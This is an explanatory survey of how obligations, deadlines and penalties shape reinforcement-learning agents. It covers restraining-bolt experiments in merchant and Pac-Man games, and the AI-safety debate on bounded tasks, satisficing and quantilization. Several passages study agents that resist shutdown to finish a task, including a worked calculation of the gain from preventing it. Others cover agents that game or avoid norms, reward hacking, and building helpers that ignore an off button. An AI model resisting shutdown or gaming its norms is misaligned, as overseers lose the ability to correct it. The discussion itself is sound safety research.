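When each step without wood earns 50 points, the merchant does best by taking the wood, but at 80 or 110 points it does best by staying with the bandits. The best policy changes at about 74 points, and it is never to obey. The ban on taking wood doesn't require more of the merchant as time passes, but the reward makes compliance an open-ended optimization target, because another step without wood always earns more points.

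The result depends on the discount factor. With a factor of 0.8, any reward between about 76 and 123 would make the merchant obey, because the extra rewards for lingering come late and count for less. Neufeld and colleagues reply that a designer may already have tuned the discount factor to the agent's main task and may not be free to change it.

The calculation also assumes that the merchant loses only one payment by taking the wood. Under the bolt's definition, "always" stays false after the first breach, so the merchant would lose every later payment too. A reward of about 22 would then be enough to deter it, and any value between 22 and 60 would make it obey. But a merchant that had taken wood once would have no payments left to lose by taking more. The impossibility therefore holds for a bolt that counts each breach separately, which a designer would want if the agent can break a norm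 more than once. In either case, the merchant would be tempted to linger if the reward were high enough, and Neufeld and colleagues report that agents in their experiments got stuck in cycles.

### Paying nothing for compliance

The proposed remedy, the normative restraining bolt, attaches a negative reward to the violation specification. This follows Anderson's idea of defining an obligation by what happens if the agent fails to meet it. The bolt no longer rewards steps without a violation, so the agent gains nothing from it by taking extra steps.

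In the wood example, suppose the merchant loses p points when it takes the wood. Obeying is worth 75 points, taking the wood is worth 143 − 0.656p, and staying with the bandits is worth −10. The merchant obeys if p is above 103.1, which is the same lower limit as before, but now there is no upper limit. A designer who is unsure how large the penalty must be can increase it without giving the merchant a reason to stay with the bandits.

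Neufeld and colleagues set a penalty of 50 points for violating the norm "visit the market before sundown" and trained the merchant for 5,000 complete runs of the game (episodes). The merchant learned to take a shorter, less profitable route and reached the market before sunset. The deadline changed its behaviour because every detour for resources risked a penalty. The evidence is the path of a trained agent on one map, so it doesn't show how often the agent would violate the norm. The researchers also had to find the penalty by trial and error.

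They tested two other sets of norms in the same way. A "pacifist" merchant loses 5 points for entering a dangerous area, and 120 if it does not hand over its goods when bandits attack it there. The second norm is a contrary-to-duty obligation, since it applies only after the merchant has broken the first. When the map forced the merchant through one dangerous area, it gave up its goods and then avoided the next. An "environmentally friendly" merchant loses 100 points each time it takes wood but gets them back if it has no wood yet. It took wood exactly once. This permission has the same effect as a bound on result, because it lets the merchant take one load and no more.

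### Resetting the automaton after a breach

Once a violation specification becomes true, it stays true, so the automaton remains in the "breached" state. The bolt would then punish the agent at every later step, whatever it did. After entering the first dangerous area, the pacifist merchant would have no reason to avoid the second, because it would lose the same points either way. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each breach.

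For an achievement obligation, the automaton returns to its initial state, because the deadline has passed and the agent can't breach the obligation again until the trigger recurs. For a maintenance obligation, it returns to the state it was in just before the breach, because the agent still has to maintain the condition until the deadline.

The difference matters for an account that must stay in credit for 30 days after opening. Suppose the owner is overdrawn from day 20 to day 24:

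| What the automaton does after a breach | Penalties |
|---|---|
| stays in "breached" | one every day from day 20 on, even after the deposit |
| returns to its initial state | 1 |
| returns to its previous state | 5 |

Returning the automaton to its previous state gives one penalty for each day of overdraft, as the violation rule of Governatori and colleagues does. If the automaton returned to its initial state instead, it would wait for the account to open again, and the owner could stay overdrawn until day 30 with only one penalty.

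This reset goes wrong if the condition fails exactly at the deadline. If the account is overdrawn on day 30, the automaton returns to the state where the obligation is in force and does not record that the deadline has come. An overdraft on day 31 would then bring another penalty, although the obligation has ended. None of the three papers by Neufeld and colleagues trains an agent on a maintenance obligation with a trigger and a deadline, so their experiments could not reveal this problem.

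The reset makes achievement obligations lapse at the deadline, like the baker's duty to deliver the wedding cake. A merchant still on the road at sundown loses 50 points once, and this norm then gives it no reason to continue to the market. To make the duty persist, the designer would have to add a norm that punishes further delay.

### Ranking norms and computing the penalties

Trial and error becomes harder when norms conflict, because the relative size of the penalties then decides which norm the agent breaks. In 2025 Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, replaced it with a calculation. The designer ranks the norms, with the merchant's trade in last place, and an algorithm finds the penalties:

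- It collects every policy that would be best under some set of penalties.
- From these, it selects the policy with the fewest expected violations of the top norm. If several tie, it compares violations of the next norm, and so on down to the trade.
- It calculates the smallest penalties that make the selected policy better than all the others.

The ranking gives the norms lexicographic priority. If no two norms ever conflict, an agent that learns the best policy provably minimizes violations of every norm at once. The proof uses a discounted count, so a violation in the distant future counts less than one today.

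In the main test, the merchant's top norm was to reach the market before sundown, and its second was to stay out of dangerous areas. The only way to the market led through a dangerous area. The merchant crossed it and arrived on time, but on the way it avoided another dangerous area that would have given it access to more resources. When Neufeld and colleagues imposed only the ban on dangerous areas, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out.

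Punishing violations therefore does not guarantee that an agent will do anything useful. It removes the reward for lingering, but an agent that can avoid every penalty by staying at home may still do so. In this test, the achievement obligation with a deadline made the difference because it penalized staying at home.

The computed penalty is 15.5 points for missing the market and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, even though the market norm ranks higher. This is probably because the merchant already earns points at the market and needs only a little more to make the journey worthwhile. The size of a penalty therefore does not show how important a norm is.

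The algorithm also found smaller penalties than the researchers had set by trial and error. The pacifist merchant needs a penalty of only 2.9 points for entering a dangerous area and 67.7 for keeping its goods, compared with 5 and 120 before. Because the agent learns a separate estimate for each norm, a designer can also suspend a norm without retraining the agent. In one test, a permission to take a single load of wood came into force after 15 steps. The merchant passed the first tree, took wood from the second and then took no more.

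Calculating the penalties for the two norms in the main test took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory. The computation required can grow exponentially with the number of states, so larger worlds need another way to find the penalties.

### A vegan Pac-Man

In 2026 Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler moved to the arcade game Pac-Man in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, using a neural network instead of a table to estimate the value of actions. Pac-Man eats 55 food pellets in a maze while two ghosts wander at random. He earns 10 points for each pellet and 500 for winning, and loses 1 point for each step. If a ghost catches him, he loses the game and 500 points. After eating a power pellet, he can eat the ghosts for 200 points each. The highest possible score is 1,795.

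The researchers combined four norms:

- Vegan: do not eat ghosts.
- A permission to eat the blue ghost, which turns "vegan" into "vegetarian".
- Hungry: eat a ghost before the score reaches 100.
- Penalty: after eating a ghost, stop for one turn.

"Hungry" is an achievement obligation, and it conflicts with "vegan". "Penalty" is a contrary-to-duty obligation. The researchers trained agents with two standard algorithms, DQN and PPO, on 83 features of the game, such as the ghosts' positions, together with the states of the automata. The table gives averages over 20 trained policies, each tested on 10,000 games. Each orange ghost eaten counts as a violation of "vegetarian".

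| Norms | Algorithm | Violations per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | DQN | 3.71 ghosts eaten; "hungry" unmet 0.65 | 84% | 1,490 |
| vegan | DQN | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| vegetarian | DQN | 0.053 | 90% | 1,214 |
| hungry | PPO | 0.056 | 83% | 1,441 |
| hungry, vegan | PPO | hungry 0.036; vegan 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
| hungry, vegan | DQN | hungry 0.41; vegan 0.09 | 18% | 44 |
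| hungry, vegetarian | DQN | hungry 0.17; vegetarian 0.21 | 89% | 1,223 |
| hungry, vegan, penalty | PPO | hungry 0.033; vegan 1.10; penalty 0.003 | 90% | 1,030 |

The vegan agents almost never eat a ghost, and they win more games than agents without norms. They score lower mainly because they give up the points for ghosts. When the "hungry" and "vegan" norms are both in force, the best compromise is to eat exactly one ghost per game, and PPO comes close, averaging 1.03.

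DQN also fails on this pair of norms. It violates "hungry" in about 41% of games and eats a ghost in about 9%, with little overlap. In the remaining half or so, it breaches neither norm, which is possible only if the score never reaches 100. The deadline depends on the agent's own play, so an agent that plays badly enough never has to meet it, much like the secretary who never calls a meeting. It is unclear from the figures whether DQN learned to avoid the deadline or simply failed to learn the game.

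The achievement obligation also took longer to learn than the prohibition. Training for 2.5 million steps was enough for "vegan", but "hungry" needed 10 million with PPO and 20 million with DQN. An agent loses points as soon as it eats a forbidden ghost, but if it passes up its last chance to eat a ghost, it loses points only when its score reaches 100.

This delay caused more trouble when the agents had to learn from images of the screen. They learned "vegan" and "vegetarian", and the best of them met "hungry" in about 93% of games. But when "hungry" conflicted with "vegan", training produced no good policies. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for not eating a ghost, which comes only at the deadline and is therefore harder to learn from than the immediate punishment for eating one.

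### When the top norm crowds out everything else

Neufeld and colleagues also argue against the strict ranking of the 2025 version. They compare two policies for a self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions. One takes the passenger to the destination, and the other leaves the car in the garage. If the car cannot have a collision in the garage, lexicographic priority favors leaving it there over taking any risk on the road, however small. The car then ignores its passenger and every lower norm, like the rover that gave its battery the same priority.

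This problem arises because the ranking compares expected numbers of violations. Once some risk of collision is unavoidable, the algorithm treats "never collide" as an instruction to minimize expected collisions, not as a condition that the car either meets or fails to meet. All lower aims then count only when policies tie exactly on expected collisions, and such ties may be rare when chance affects outcomes.

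Their alternative scores each policy by a weighted sum of the agent's game score, as a share of the maximum, and the share of possible violations it avoids for each norm. The game score has a weight of 1, the lowest-ranked norm b, the next b<sup>2</sup>, and so on. Norms of equal importance can share a rank. A large enough b reproduces the strict ranking, while a smaller one lets a big improvement on a lower norm outweigh a slight loss on a higher one.

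Suppose a car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision on each trip, completing the trip counts as 1, and avoiding a collision counts as b. Driving scores 1 + 0.9999b and staying in the garage scores b, so the car drives as long as b is below 10,000. The designer still has to choose b, but that choice now explicitly sets how much risk a trip is worth.

The researchers set b at 10 for Pac-Man and searched for the penalties that gave the highest weighted score. They tried 100 combinations for each set of norms, with penalties between 50 and 5,000 points. For "vegan" alone, the search produced a penalty of 1,637 points per ghost, about eight times what a ghost is worth in the game. Training one policy for 20 million steps takes around five hours on a single processor core. Each trial used five policies, so such a search can take about 2,500 hours of processor time.

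They then checked how the choice of b affects agents that should rank "hungry" above "vegetarian". Lowering b considerably reduces violations of "vegetarian" and only slightly increases violations of "hungry". This supports the proposed weakening, although the researchers ran the search only for b = 10 and rescored its results for other values. A new search might have found better penalties for a stricter ranking.

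Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, keeps the ranking but adds a tolerance margin. His example has three actions:

| Action | Expected violations | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | 1 | 20 |
| c | 0.2 | 15 |

Strict priority selects a. With a margin of 0.3, the agent first keeps every action within 0.3 violations of the best one, which leaves a and c, and then selects c for its higher reward. The margin prevents tiny differences in risk from determining the choice. Unlike a weighted sum, however, this method doesn't weigh the gain in reward against the added risk, so the agent would also select c if its reward were 10.1. Because the agent applies the margin at every decision, small concessions can add up over a long task.

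A third option is to set a required level of safety. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) consider only policies that satisfy a norm with at least a given probability, and seek the one that earns the most reward for the agent's mission. If the threshold for avoiding a collision were 99.99%, the car with a risk of 1 in 10,000 could leave the garage, and it would gain nothing by becoming safer. The threshold is a bound on result, like the rover's cut-off for acting on a forecast.

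Makarova and Abbas tested their algorithm on two models, one with four states and one with six. The algorithm always keeps to the threshold but may settle on a policy that a larger change could improve. In one test on the six-state model, it found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs, even with some random exploration. Their logic can express a limit on the number of steps, but they did not test any deadlines.

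### Correcting, pruning and gaming

Other researchers correct a trained agent's decisions instead of changing its rewards. Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent follow its learned policy until it is about to violate a norm. A logic program then computes an emergency plan that avoids the violation or makes it as minor as possible. New norms therefore do not require retraining. Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *OFTEN-DEEPRL*, build such corrections into the training of the neural network.

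Neufeld and colleagues compare both methods with their own on Pac-Man:

| Method | Vegan: violations | Vegan: score | Vegetarian: violations | Vegetarian: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normative restraining bolt, PPO | 0.005 | 839 | 0.024 | 963 |
| Normative restraining bolt, DQN | 0.009 | 869 | 0.053 | 1,214 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 0.06 | 825 | 0.03 | 1,139 |
| Emergency plans | 0.19 | 793 | 0.05 | 900 |

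The bolts clearly do better on "vegan". On "vegetarian" the result is mixed, since OFTEN-DEEPRL has fewer violations than DQN and a higher score than PPO. The bolts used more training steps, although each step of the other methods is considerably slower. The two planning methods need an abstract model of the game and handle only maintenance obligations, so they can't be compared with the bolts on "hungry", which has a deadline.

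An agent punished for violations can still decide that a breach is worth the penalty. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) compares punishment with removing illegal actions from the agent's plans. In its simulation, a robot arm pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells, and the law forbids the centre cell. One version of the agent adds a fixed penalty for each predicted violation, and it reached its goal far more often than it obeyed the law. Another version discards any plan step that would break the law, and it obeyed in 64.7% of runs, 5.9 times as often as an agent without laws.

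The arm did not reach 100% compliance because it misjudged where the cube was or would go. When the researchers added a margin for this uncertainty, compliance rose to 88.7%, and the arm also completed its task more often. Neufeld and colleagues' bolts avoid such errors because the game supplies correct labels, such as "ghost eaten" or "score 100". Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that had to recognize events itself might receive undeserved penalties or escape deserved ones.

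An agent may also look for ways around a norm. Alcaraz calls this "norm avoidance" and compares it to reward hacking, where an agent collects its reward without doing what the designer wanted. If a norm has exceptions, the agent may deliberately create the conditions for one. Designers also fail to foresee some breaches that they would welcome. *Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026) adds the human values behind the norms to the ranked bolts, so that an agent may violate a norm when those values justify it.

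Every duty in the games also ends when the game does, but a working agent's duties may have no such end. A merchant that lingers with the bandits collects payments for 15 steps before the game ends. Without that limit, it could go on collecting, and at a discount factor of 0.9 an endless series of payments would be worth ten times a single one. During training, the merchant can miss sundown in thousands of games, without real consequences, before it learns to arrive on time. A clinic that learned the 72-hour rule this way would first miss the deadline for many real breaches.

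## A finished task and the remaining doubt that it is finished

The Pac-Man agents could be certain whether they had eaten a ghost, because the game reported it. An agent that fills a tank or pays a bill in the real world has to judge from imperfect evidence whether it has succeeded. Some AI safety researchers argue that this doubt can turn a limited task into an unlimited one. If the agent aims to make success as probable as possible, it may always have something left to do.

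### A million paperclips and a full cauldron

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagines an AI system, far more capable than any person, whose goal is to make at least one million paperclips. The system would keep making paperclips after reaching a million, because a reasonable agent never puts the probability that it has failed at exactly zero. It may have miscounted, or its memories may be false. A few more paperclips slightly reduce the risk of a shortfall, and an agent that values nothing else loses nothing by making them. *Superintelligence 12*, a post from an online reading group on the book, gives a version with only ten paperclips, in which the agent always gains more by becoming surer that there are ten than by doing nothing.

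Bostrom then tightens the goal to exactly one million paperclips. An extra one would count as failure, so the agent stops producing them. It can still recount them, inspect each one again and build more computers to search for mistakes it has overlooked. Accepting any number from 999,000 to 1,001,000 doesn't help, because the agent can doubt whether the true number lies in that range.

Nate Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, uses a smaller task. Soares was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe. His example comes from the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Soares supposes that the broom runs a program that scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, and that it chooses the action with the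 highest expected score. That score is just the probability of success:

expected score = 1 × P(full) + 0 × P(not full) = P(full)

A broom that is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full will still use any spare resources to become more certain, even though its goal looks bounded because it earns nothing for extra water. It keeps fetching water in case the cauldron leaks or "full" means slightly above the brim. The program's second fault, described in MIRI's transcript of the talk, is that the score leaves out other things Mickey cares about, such as not flooding the workshop.

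Filling a cauldron is an achievement obligation with a clear bound on the result. That bound specifies how much water is enough, but not how sure the agent must be that the water is there.

The argument that an agent will never finish because it is never certain also needs the premise that some available action would reduce its doubt. An agent that suspects it is hallucinating its paperclips gains nothing by making more, since it could be hallucinating those too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows more generally that if an agent gets additional options and the old ones stay just as good, the best expected value it can attain cannot fall but may not rise. It does not show whether a trained agent would use the new options well. Bostrom's argument therefore assumes that there is always another useful check. This is plausible for a very capable agent, which could at least spend its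 resources looking for better checks. If no check would help, an agent with no other aim has no reason either to continue or to stop.

### How much effort a small doubt is worth

A simple model shows when the agent stops. Suppose it puts the chance that it has failed at 10%, and each unit of effort, such as another round of inspection and repair, halves that chance. After e units, the chance of failure is

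0.1 × 2<sup>−e</sup>

Let each unit cost 1 and let failure cost a penalty D. The agent then chooses e to minimize its total expected cost:

e + D × 0.1 × 2<sup>−e</sup>

The kth unit saves 0.1 × D / 2<sup>k</sup>, so it is worth buying if this exceeds 1. With a penalty of 50, the first unit saves 2.50, the second 1.25 and the third about 0.63, so the agent stops after two. With a penalty of 5,000, the eighth unit saves 1.95 and the ninth 0.98, so it stops after eight.

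| What governs the agent's effort | Units of effort | Remaining chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 50, each unit costs 1 | 2 | 2.5% |
| A rule that 99% is enough | 4 | 0.6% |
| Penalty of 5,000, each unit costs 1 | 8 | 0.04% |
| Penalty of 5 million, each unit costs 1 | 18 | 0.00004% |
| Any penalty, effort is free | no stopping point | always falling, never zero |

Effort grows slowly here because each unit is assumed to halve the risk, so doubling the penalty adds only one more unit. If the chance of failure were 0.1 / (1 + e) instead, the agent would put in 1 unit at a penalty of 50, 21 at 5,000 and 706 at 5 million. It would still stop, but a large penalty would produce a great deal of work. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a model of long-running personal AI assistants, the cost of effort rises with the square of the effort, while the returns diminish.

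Bostrom's paperclip maker belongs in the last row of the table. It has no other use for steel or energy, so it loses nothing by continuing, and no level of certainty is enough to make it stop. An agent that gives success lexicographic priority over saving resources behaves the same way even when it has other uses for them, as the self-driving car that never left the garage did. Under a maintenance obligation, the agent can also doubt whether the condition will hold at every future moment of the period, as with the rover's battery.

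### What a deadline changes

Suppose the cauldron only has to be full at noon. After noon, nothing the broom does can affect whether the cauldron was full. Another inspection might make the broom more confident, but it would not make success more likely, so a broom that maximizes the chance of success has no reason to keep inspecting. A broom rewarded for its own confidence would still have a reason to do so.

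The deadline has to be a definite time. "Fill the cauldron as soon as possible" discourages long preparations, since they would delay the result. But further checking could always be useful, because a broom that finds the cauldron empty can still fill it late.

A noon deadline may concentrate work in the hours before it rather than reduce the work. Suppose effort carries no penalty and a broom can do one unit an hour. If it starts at 9:00, it completes three units by noon and leaves a 1.25% chance of failure. With a second broom, it could complete six units by noon and cut that chance to about 0.16%. Without the deadline, the first broom could reach the same level alone by 15:00. The deadline therefore gives it a stronger reason to get help.

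A deadline can reduce the total if working fast raises the price of each unit. An agent with a penalty of 5,000 buys eight units at a price of 1, but only seven at a price of 3. A deadline may also be too close for some preparations to be worthwhile. *Superintelligence 12* says that short time horizons make investing in infrastructure less valuable than working directly on the task. If enchanting a second broom takes a week, the first broom won't try it at 9:00 for a noon deadline, but it might enchant hundreds if it had a year.

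Developers can also apply a time limit in training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, discusses "myopic" training, which ignores outcomes beyond a limited horizon, so the agent has no incentive to learn elaborate preparations that pay off only later. The paper cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which this method, combined with an overseer's approval or disapproval of the agent's steps, prevented language-model agents from gaming their rewards over several steps.

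### A price or a budget for effort

In the model, putting a price on effort is enough to make the agent stop. But someone has to choose that price, and the amount of effort the agent buys depends on the ratio of the price to the penalty. If a unit of effort cost 0.01 instead of 1, an agent with a penalty of 50 would buy eight units instead of two. The bound therefore loosens as computing or labour becomes cheaper.

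The penalty on effort must also account for the harm that the effort does to others. A pail of water may take the broom almost no effort to carry and still ruin the floor. Delegation raises a similar problem. Soares describes a system that meets the technical definition of suspending its operations while an agent it has built continues to fill the cauldron. If the designer penalized the broom only for its own work, the broom could likewise avoid the penalty by delegating.

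A commenter in the reading group suggested limiting effort directly instead, with a fixed budget for the computing, space and energy that an agent may use to make ten paperclips. But an agent that maximizes its chance of success within the budget will use all of it, even if a tenth would have been enough. The designer also still has to specify whose energy counts.

### When good enough is enough

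A probability threshold removes the need to quantify how bad failure would be. If the threshold is 99%, the agent in the model stops after four units, however large the penalty. Some learning algorithms contain such a rule. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) describes one that stops exploring once its chosen option meets a required level with probability at least 1 − δ, which is 99% when δ is 0.01.

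The agent stops only if it can reach the threshold. Suppose there is an additional 2% chance that the cauldron has a flaw no inspection can find. The agent then never reaches 99%, so it never stops. An agent that weighs a penalty of 50 against the effort required still stops after two units.

Shinriki and colleagues found a related problem when they simulated agents that repeatedly choose among options with unknown payoffs. An agent whose target was higher than any option could deliver never stopped exploring. Adjusting the target in light of evidence reduced its losses. Such adjustment is sensible for a forager, but allowing it would greatly weaken a duty, because the agent would then decide for itself how much is enough.

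A threshold also doesn't determine which plan the agent uses. Bostrom imagines an AI that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of producing its million paperclips. The first plan it thinks of might be the one that maximizes the probability of success, with all the factories and computers that requires. The AI would accept that plan without looking for another because it meets the threshold.

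Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Stuart Armstrong, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), argues that a satisficer able to modify itself may turn itself into a maximizer. A maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected value, so it produces at least as much expected value as a satisficer would. If the satisficer's target is within reach, becoming a maximizer is therefore one way to meet it, and may be easier than working out a detailed plan.

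A commenter on Armstrong's post gave an example in which the satisficer has to change. Sally wants an expected prize of at least nine paperclips from a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, she gets ten.

- As a satisficer, Sally would accept the nine, so before the toss her expected prize is (8 + 9) / 2 = 8.5, which is below her target.
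- As a maximizer, she would hold out for ten, so her expected prize is (8 + 10) / 2 = 9, which meets it.

Other commenters pointed out that Sally could adopt the strategy "refuse the first offer" before the toss without rewriting herself, although in this game she would then act just as a maximizer does. They also noted that a satisficer has no preference among the options that meet its target. Armstrong's inequality shows that becoming a maximizer can be one of those options, but it doesn't show that the agent will choose it. The title of his post therefore overstates the result, but designers still have no guarantee that a satisficer will avoid the dangerous option, because the definition of satisficing doesn't exclude it.

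Requiring the satisficer to maintain its success creates another difficulty. According to one reply in the discussion, an agent whose expected value must never again fall below the target could blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the target, because no new information could then lower its estimate. A clinic could similarly avoid discovering data breaches by never reading its logs. A maintenance obligation therefore has to concern the condition itself, not the agent's confidence in it.

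### Choosing at random among the better plans

Jessica Taylor's proposal, quantilization, specifies how an agent should choose among acceptable plans. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it as a way to formalize satisficing. The designer starts with a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it. *When to use quantilization* defines a q-quantilizer as an agent that ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

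For the cauldron, the base distribution might describe how human apprentices fill one. A 0.1-quantilizer would rank their methods by how reliably they fill the cauldron and choose one at random from the best 10%. Most of these methods would involve using a bucket and checking the water level before leaving. The agent takes its standard of sufficient effort from people who do such work, much as the law on "best efforts" does.

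The method limits harm because it makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution. If one apprentice in a million would flood the workshop, a 0.01-quantilizer floods it with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, while a maximizer would flood it every time if flooding ranked highest. More generally, the expected harm from relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that from relying on the base distribution, whatever the designer left out of the utility function. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing from a large heap of apples in which one is rotten. A random pick is probably safe, but a search for the most extreme apple might find the rotten one.

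Quantilization also partly addresses Armstrong's objection. Building a maximizer may be a good way to satisfice, but if people would hardly ever do it, a quantilizer will rarely do it either.

The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from, which is hardest to answer for tasks no person has done. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers also do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

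Repetition is a particular problem for maintenance because small risks add up over many decisions, as they did over the rover's many steps. If the agent quantilizes each step of a plan separately, the factors of 1/q multiply. With q at 0.1, a harmful sequence of three steps can become up to 1,000 times as likely as in the base distribution.

### How hard should an agent optimize?

These remedies all limit optimization. Their supporters often cite Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, a full cauldron is a reasonable sign of a job well done, but it stops being one when an agent does everything it can to fill the cauldron.

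*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a version of this for agents that maximize an imperfect proxy for what people value. Unless the designers specify the proxy in astronomical detail, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe. But if its capability is limited enough, the same agent can improve on the existing state of affairs. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law". The result supports moderate optimization, but it concerns a formal model and does not identify how much optimization is right for a particular system.

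Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimization. In its paper, Google DeepMind doesn't expect making an agent optimize less strongly across the board to be worth the lost performance. Such a limit restricts the agent's planning and execution even where they are harmless. This objection doesn't undermine the argument for having some limit. But a developer who stays well below an unknown breaking point will probably give up some useful work, which makes task-specific limits more attractive than a general one.

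### Switching off an agent that is almost finished

A bounded task can also give an agent a reason to resist interruption. Suppose the penalty in the effort model is 5,000 and the operator wants to switch the agent off after two units of effort. The remaining 2.5% risk carries an expected penalty of 125. If the agent could continue to eight units, the six more units of effort and the remaining expected penalty would total about 8, so it would gain about 117 by preventing the shutdown. With a penalty of 50, it would gain only 1.75 by resisting a shutdown before its first unit, and nothing by resisting one after its second.

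If effort has no downside for an agent, it always has something to lose from being shut down until a deadline puts the outcome beyond its influence. Under a maintenance obligation, the reason to keep running usually lasts until the end date, since an agent that is off cannot repair a lapse. Clark (2026) argues more generally in *The Veto Variable* that an interruption sets back any agent with a settled goal that requires it to keep operating. The argument does not cover agents with incomplete preferences or agents uncertain about their goals.

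One remedy is to let the operator's order cancel the duty, as one norm can cancel another in the system of Hindriks and van Riemsdijk. The agent could then shut down without breaching any duty. Soares shows why this is harder for a maximizer. If the broom scores 1 for being suspended once someone presses a button, it may try to prevent the press or cause it, depending on which makes a high score easier to get.

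One can adjust the scores so that the broom expects the same value whether or not someone presses the button. But the broom then acts as if nobody will ever press it. It doesn't deliberately tamper with the button, though it is willing to build helpers that ignore the button.

A quantilizer may still have an incentive to keep options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilizers among other decision rules, but its results concern tendencies across many possible objectives, so they do not predict what a quantilizer with a particular goal and base distribution will do.

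### What the obligation leaves to the decision rule

The obligations in the logics are tests of conduct, and none requires an agent to maximize anything. Suppose two debtors pay on the due date. One is 90% sure that her transfer will arrive in time, and the other phones the bank three times until he is 99.99% sure. If both transfers arrive in time, both debtors have complied, and his extra certainty makes no difference. If hers fails, she is in breach because the creditor has not been paid, not because she made too few calls.

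On this view, the endless checking comes from a decision rule that somebody added to the obligation, namely "choose the action that makes compliance most probable". The same obligation could be combined with a different rule, such as "stop when compliance is 99% probable" or "stop when the burden of another check outweighs its benefit".

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes this separation explicit for AI agents. It expresses goals as formulas of linear temporal logic, such as one for a robot that has to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. An optimal agent maximizes the probability that the formula comes true. A bounded agent only has to achieve at least 1 − δ times that maximum, where δ is its permitted failure rate. If the best possible robot would succeed 95% of the time and δ is 0.1, a success rate of 85.5% is enough.

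The definition of a bounded agent assumes that the agent is competent, but not that it satisfies the rationality axioms of decision theory. Richens and colleagues prove that any agent that meets this definition for sufficiently complex goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. An agent can therefore be highly capable without trying to raise its probability of success by the last fraction of a percent.

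But δ sets a minimum for success and no maximum for effort, so a bounded failure rate permits an agent to stop without requiring it to. If the best achievable chance is close to 100%, an agent in the effort model meets a standard of 99% whether it stops after four units or continues for forty.

Separating the obligation from the decision rule therefore shows where the problem arises but does not solve it. An agent has to act before it knows the outcome, so it needs some rule for dealing with risk. The rover's designers supplied one by letting it drop a goal as soon as it believed it had succeeded. They treated belief as a yes or no, which hides the threshold of evidence the rover needs to form a belief. For obligations of means, the law's rule is reasonable care.

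*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposes a similar standard for software agents, based on Simon's idea of bounded rationality. It suggests judging a decision by the information, time and resources the agent had when making it. Deciding to stop is then part of the task, as are keeping to a budget and asking a human supervisor for help, so a broom that keeps fetching water after the cauldron is full is doing its job badly.

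A designer who writes the agent's program can choose such a rule directly, but has less direct control over the rule a learning agent follows. Even under the normative restraining bolts of Neufeld and colleagues, training favours the policy with the highest expected value, which reintroduces maximization.

Maier and colleagues point out that training almost never produces an agent that exactly maximizes the specified objective, because the network can represent only some policies, the training data are limited, and the search for the best policy is imperfect. They regard this gap as a danger, since the agent may pursue something its developers did not intend. The gap also means that researchers cannot infer from the training objective alone that an agent will keep checking a finished task, so they have to test when it stops.

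## Language models told to keep a level or meet a deadline

A language model receives its duties as instructions in ordinary language, so nothing in its program makes it stop at a threshold or a date. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether two such models could keep a level near a target, which requires them to stop raising it once it is high enough.

### Keeping one level and keeping two

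The level belongs to a simulated body and has a target of 100. At each step, the model reads the level and decides how many potatoes to eat. Eating raises the level, and a random change then moves it a few units up or down. The model cannot lower the level itself, so if the level is too high, the model has to eat nothing and wait.

The model loses reward only if the level is far below or far above the target. The task is therefore a maintenance obligation with both a floor and a ceiling, whereas the bank balance had only a floor. The instructions give no end date.

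In a harder version, the model has to keep two independent levels at once. In one of two other tasks, the model harvests potatoes from a field that regrows more slowly when overharvested. In the other, it divides up to 10 units a step between two harvests. Each additional unit of a harvest brings less reward than the last, so the model does best by keeping the two balanced.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran each task 10 times, for 100 steps each, on GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both are small models from 2024 that their developers have since replaced, and the February 2026 revision of the paper adds no newer ones. The paper gives no overall scores, but levitation-opensource's *BioBlue*, the project's code repository, has a short verdict for each task:

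| Task | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one level | generally succeeded | generally succeeded |
| Keep two levels | failed, sometimes extremely | failed |
| Harvest a field that regrows | failed partially | failed partially |
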